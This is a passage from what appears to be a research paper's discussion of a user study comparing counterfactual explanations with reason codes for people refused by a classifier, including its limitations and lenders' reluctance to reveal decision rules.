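Participants succeeded clearly more often with two counterfactuals than with reason codes. They also finished sooner when one of the counterfactuals fitted the timetable, but later when neither did. The average times count only successful plans, so when neither counterfactual fitted, reason codes led to faster success but for fewer students. Which explanation is better in that case depends on whether a delay or another refusal does more harm.

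The misaligned timetables were designed to make the counterfactual slow, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Reason codes also had an advantage because in a logistic regression one ranking of the skills is correct for every applicant, which may not be true of a more complex classifier. Finally, the participants were advising fictional students for a bonus of at most ten cents per task, rather than deciding what to do after being refused themselves.

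Lenders may resist giving applicants longer lists of counterfactuals, because enough examples reveal the decision rule. For the loan classifier, an applicant who knew that the boundary was straight could draw it from two points, (1, 0) and (0, 2).
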